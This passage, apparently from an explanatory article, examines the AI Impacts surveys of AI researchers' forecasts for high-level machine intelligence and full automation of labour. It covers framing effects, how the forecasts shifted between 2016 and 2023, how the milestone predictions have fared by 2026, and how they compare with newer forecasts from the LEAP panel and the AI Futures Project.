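which puts the chance of undisrupted science over the next 20 years at no more than one in a thousand. Hardly any researcher can have believed that. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a former AI Impacts employee, also doubts this explanation, because it requires people to have read the wording more closely than they probably did. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* goes through most of the proposed causes and finds none completely satisfactory.

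Respondents might instead have taken "full automation of labour" to mean that machines have actually replaced the workers. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi suggested that the gap would make sense if people expected humans to bar AI from at least one job. The instructions ruled out this reading, although the phrase invites it. The AI Impacts printout shows that the occupation version repeated the reminder in its question about the last job to be automated. Some people will have ignored it, but it is hard to believe that enough did to move the median by 50 years.

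Another possible explanation is that respondents may have taken "tasks" to mean mental work and "occupations" to mean both mental and physical work. Their forecasts for individual jobs don't fit this explanation well. AI research needs very little dexterity, yet they expected it to be automated 20 years after surgery and 40 years after truck driving. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee within six years.

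The LessWrong post's best guess is that people may think of a task as narrow and well specified, and of a job as including vague responsibilities that no list of tasks would capture. The post adds that examples of narrow tasks shown before the HLMI question could have encouraged this, which can't have happened in 2016 because the question was on the first page and the examples came four pages later. The guess about how people understand "task" still seems plausible, and it is close to Grace's remark about five-minute tasks.

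Researchers could test nearly all of these ideas by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the survey. They could ask half of the FAOL group to assume undisrupted science, or ask about FAOL without asking about any jobs first. They could have the HLMI group name the hardest task they can think of before giving a date. They could also ask for separate dates for feasibility and adoption. The LessWrong post also proposes putting both the HLMI and FAOL questions to the same people, to see whether they notice the conflict. In the October 2025 paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues still wrote, "We do not know what accounts for this gap", and their discussion of the gap reports no such experiment.

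### Extrapolating from a researcher's own subfield

The survey's third route to a date avoided asking about the future at all. It used Robin Hanson's questions about past progress in each respondent's subfield. If someone has worked there for y years and the subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance to human-level performance in that time, then at a constant rate the remaining time is

y × (1 − f) / f.

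A researcher who has worked in computer vision for six years and thinks the field has come 20% of the way in that time would get an estimate of 24 more years (6 × 0.8 / 0.2).

Hanson had found that this method, which assumes a constant rate of progress, gave much later dates than direct questions. In the 2023 survey it gave a median of 19 years, slightly earlier than the direct forecast for HLMI and far earlier than the one for FAOL. It therefore doesn't support the late FAOL dates, but two opposing biases make it an imperfect check on the HLMI forecast too. Assuming a constant rate makes the dates too late if progress is accelerating, and about two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. Using the median area makes the dates too early, because HLMI depends on the slowest area.

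### Whether the answers were beliefs at all

Alexander concluded that a framing effect of this size "makes it hard to argue AI experts actually have a strong opinion on this." Grace largely agreed. She told Wiblin and Harris that respondents were probably "barely giving it any thought", which is plausible because the survey took 12 minutes and had dozens of boxes to fill in. Averaging the answers doesn't solve the problem, because a question's wording pushes most people the same way. A larger sample makes the average more precise without removing the bias. Averaging works for guesses at the number of jelly beans in a jar because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel.

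Still, respondents given either wording expected the four jobs to be automated in the same order: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon, then AI researcher. Both groups also placed HLMI between the surgeon and the AI researcher. Two separate groups would not agree on this by guessing at random. Researchers seem to have had fairly stable views about which tasks are harder for machines, but much less stable views about how long automating them would take.

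Grace and colleagues accept that the framing effects are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, and that even the aggregate answer to a single question may be an inaccurate guide. But they argue that AI researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses", and that these guesses can be combined with trend data and other forecasting methods. Grace had made a more modest claim in 2018, calling researchers' direct answers about dates "a small amount of evidence". She did not expect them to know the year, but thought they might be able to tell whether HLMI was three years away or fifty. The 2016 answers are consistent enough for that rough distinction, since the typical researcher put an even chance of HLMI decades away under every version of the question.

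## What happened to the forecasts between 2016 and 2026

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, so these surveys are much easier to compare with the original than other polls are. Researchers' combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year in the six years after the 2016 survey, then by 13 years in the next 15 months.

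| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

### Six quiet years and a jump

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues were the first to return to authors from the same two conferences, but they changed the definition of HLMI. They defined it for their 296 respondents as machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier to achieve than the 2016 definition, which covered every task, so the forecast date should have been earlier. Instead it was 2060, compared with the 2058 that the same team calculated from the 2016 answers. Either researchers had come to expect HLMI slightly later or they paid little attention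 to the definition, and the comparison is too loose to show which.

AI Impacts ran its own repeat of the survey between June and August 2022. GPT-3 had been writing fluent prose for two years by then, yet the HLMI date was still 2060. (That is the date in the journal article. AI Impacts first reported 2059, and one passage in the article puts the forecast at 37 years, which would also be 2059.) The FAOL date moved 26 years later, to 2164. That probably means little, because sampling error alone could move the 2016 date by about 25 years. In the journal article, Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date as 2136, although the original paper's forecast of 122 years implies 2138. They don't explain the difference, but it is much smaller than the sampling error.

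The jump came in October 2023, when the HLMI date fell to 2047 and the FAOL date to 2116. The team had invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS) and ICML, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the jump. The team also tested the change among people who got the fixed-probabilities wording, and both shifts were statistically significant (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.005 for FAOL).

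OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022, and this very likely contributed to the change. Still, two surveys of mostly different people can't show what changed anyone's mind. Forecasts for narrow tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier forecasts in the second and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year. Respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move than a date 37 years away. Even so, one might have expected ChatGPT's release to change near-term forecasts by more than a year.

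The oddities of the 2016 answers survived the jump. FAOL was still about 70 years further away than HLMI, and respondents educated in Asia still gave earlier dates than those educated in North America. People with the fixed-years wording put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, twice as far as the 17 years from people with the fixed-probabilities wording. Even the later of these two figures was sooner than the combined forecast from 2022, which helps to show how large the jump was. (Pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers, as Adamczewski did, gives 2073 instead of 2047.)

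Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but their expectations about what would follow it hardly changed. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI.

A fourth survey followed in December 2024. Its results, which AI Impacts still listed as "coming soon" in October 2025, are now out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part and that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the forecast date.

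More than half of the AI researchers in a newer poll about policy favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026).

### The 10% chance by 2025

The 2016 respondents collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive. This is very weak evidence against their forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. Among people asked directly about a ten-year period, the median answer was a more cautious 1%, which implies a 99% chance that HLMI would not arrive. The actual outcome was therefore only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely under the more cautious forecast.

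The non-event does change what the 2016 curve implies today. Anyone who accepted the curve should now remove the part that has failed to happen:

P(HLMI by 2061 | no HLMI by 2025) = (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.44.

A forecaster who updated only on the passage of time would now put the even chance in the year when the original curve reaches 55%. The curve rises by about one percentage point a year there, so the updated date would be in the second half of the 2060s. Real researchers instead moved their dates earlier, so what they learned from the progress they saw must have outweighed the effect of time passing.

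### The milestones as a test

Judging probabilities such as 10% takes a large set of forecasts, because a single outcome can't show whether one was accurate. In 2018, Grace and colleagues suggested using the survey's 32 milestones for this, since many of them were due within a decade. The combined forecast gave 20 of the 32 at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, by mid-2026. Even well-calibrated forecasters would not expect all 20 to happen on time, because a task with a 60% chance of being feasible by 2026 should still miss the deadline four times in ten.

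The surveys counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than ...", whether or not any lab wanted to. This makes some milestones hard to score, because nobody may have tried them. Patrick Levermore made an early attempt at scoring the forecasts in 2023. In his judgement, respondents had expected nine milestones by then and ten had been met, which is a very good result. The results as of late 2026 are more mixed. The table compares the forecasts for eight milestones with what has happened since.

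| Milestone | 2016 date for a 50% chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Missed |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | Mid-2022 | Close by 2019, never shown |
| Write a history essay that gets high grades at school and passes plagiarism detectors | Early 2026 | Met by 2023 |
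| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | Early 2034 | Not met, not yet due |
| Write a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | Unsettled, not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely and autonomously find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Mostly met in 2026 |

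AI reached the poker milestone almost exactly when forecast. In July 2019 the program Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It played separate hands rather than a tournament, but the milestone only requires play good enough to win one.

StarCraft is harder to judge. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players in 2019, but that doesn't show it could beat the very best of them half the time, as the milestone required. The description in the 2018 paper breaks off after "at least 50", but the label in the later surveys specifies play "via video of screen", and AlphaStar received information about the game as structured data. A leading lab could quite possibly have closed both gaps within a year, but DeepMind moved on to other work and the question stayed open.

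The laundry forecast was clearly too early. A research system called SpeedFolding set a record in 2022 by folding 30 to 40 garments an hour, but a shop employee folds many times faster. No lab was within a year of matching that speed in early 2022, so the forecast was wrong even under the "feasible" clause.

AI could write the school essay about three years earlier than respondents forecast. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a test for American high-school students that includes essays. Its text would pass the plagiarism detectors of 2016, which looked for copied passages. Software that tries to recognise AI writing came later, and a strict reader could argue that it should count as a plagiarism detector too.

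The largest errors were in mathematics. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human score was 90. A month later, a system from the start-up Axiom solved all 12 problems from the 2025 exam, though some only after the contestants' time was up. This level of performance took less than ten years to reach, whereas the 2016 respondents had given it an even chance of happening within 34 years.

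The respondents had put the theorem milestone another decade further off. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. This does not fully meet the milestone, because people had posed these problems and the description also requires the machine to generate the theorems itself, routinely and without help. But it would be strange to claim that a leading lab could not meet the milestone within a year.

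The Go task, by contrast, limited a program to about as many training games as a top human player has played. The survey's description estimated that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself, and that the champion Lee Sedol had played 50,000 in his life. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that beat Lee after only 4.9 million games, still about a hundred times as many as Lee had played. The task measures how efficiently a program learns, and labs that can easily generate millions of games have little reason to work on it.

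The bestseller forecast is the least settled of the eight, because a place on the list depends on fame and marketing as well as quality. Respondents' predicted date moved earlier, to about 2038 in the 2022 survey and about 2030 in the 2023 survey, according to the news site The Decoder.

Of the 20 milestones that respondents expected AI to reach by 2026, ten were language, speech or coding tasks of the kind that current models do every day, such as answering factual questions or writing a simple sorting program. Their timing for these was reasonably good. They were much worse at comparing different kinds of task, since they expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best Putnam entrants. The respondents' agreement about which jobs were harder to automate therefore did not guarantee that they had the order right.

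When Grace and colleagues compared 18 task forecasts from 2016 with those from the repeat surveys, 15 had moved to later dates, which seems to contradict this picture of rapid progress. The 2018 paper's chart also shows 18 tasks, so the comparison probably leaves out the other 14. Part of the shift was unavoidable, because four of the 18 tasks had 2016 forecast dates that had passed by October 2023, and a new forecast can't give a past date. The team kept every old task in the survey, even those it might have considered already achieved, so respondents had to give a future date for writing a school essay, which ChatGPT could already do.

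The changes for occupations are more informative, because none of the 2016 dates had passed. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 group for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, but an earlier date for AI researchers. The milestones show the same split, with physical work taking longer than researchers expected in 2016 and intellectual work taking less time.

### What other forecasters expect in 2026

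By early 2026, the 2047 date was relatively late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that prediction markets and models that extrapolate from the computing power used to train AI give central estimates in the 2030s. The review mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", though the survey asked only about feasibility.

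Every group uses its own definition, so the dates below do not all refer to the same event.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2061 |
| 2016 survey, FAOL | For any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply | 50% by 2138 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |
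| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), part of a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel, which includes computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry, forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Its dates were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for 75%, but both assume that this happens this century, so the 2050 date is not directly comparable with the 2047 from the 2023 survey. With an 80% chance of it happening this century, the overall probability reaches 50%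 when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which puts the unconditional date somewhere around 2057.

That is only four years before the 2016 forecast for HLMI, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047 under the same condition. After ten years of progress, some well-informed groups still do not expect human-level AI soon.

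The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the other extreme. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later, the forecasts changed a lot. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

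They then extended several trends, including the quality of AI's research judgement and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does. Most of these simple extrapolations pointed to a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters expected one in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In the 2016 survey, respondents who were asked for a date gave AI research an even chance of being automated within 50 years, by 2066.

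The AI Futures Project's date is more than 20 years earlier than the LEAP panel's, mainly because they disagree about how much AI speeds up its own development. Definitions don't explain the gap, since the project's standard for white-collar work is if anything higher. If AI is already speeding up its own development, and each improvement speeds up the next, extending past progress in a straight line gives dates that are far too late. The evidence for this is METR's estimate for one company, which has a wide range, and the share due to AI is a guess. METR published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. But the panel answered in April and May, six months before that estimate, so its 2050 date doesn't take it into account.

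### Whether experts have been too slow

Recent short-term forecasts give some reason to discount the later dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution about a year later. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take human experts 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

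Todd collected similar cases from the previous 18 months, including his own forecasts for the panel. He had been more optimistic than most, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

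His sample consists largely of benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where progress has been fastest. He also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The cases are good evidence that experts have underestimated AI's abilities in mathematics and software since 2025, but much weaker evidence about HLMI, which also requires machines to do physical tasks such as folding laundry.
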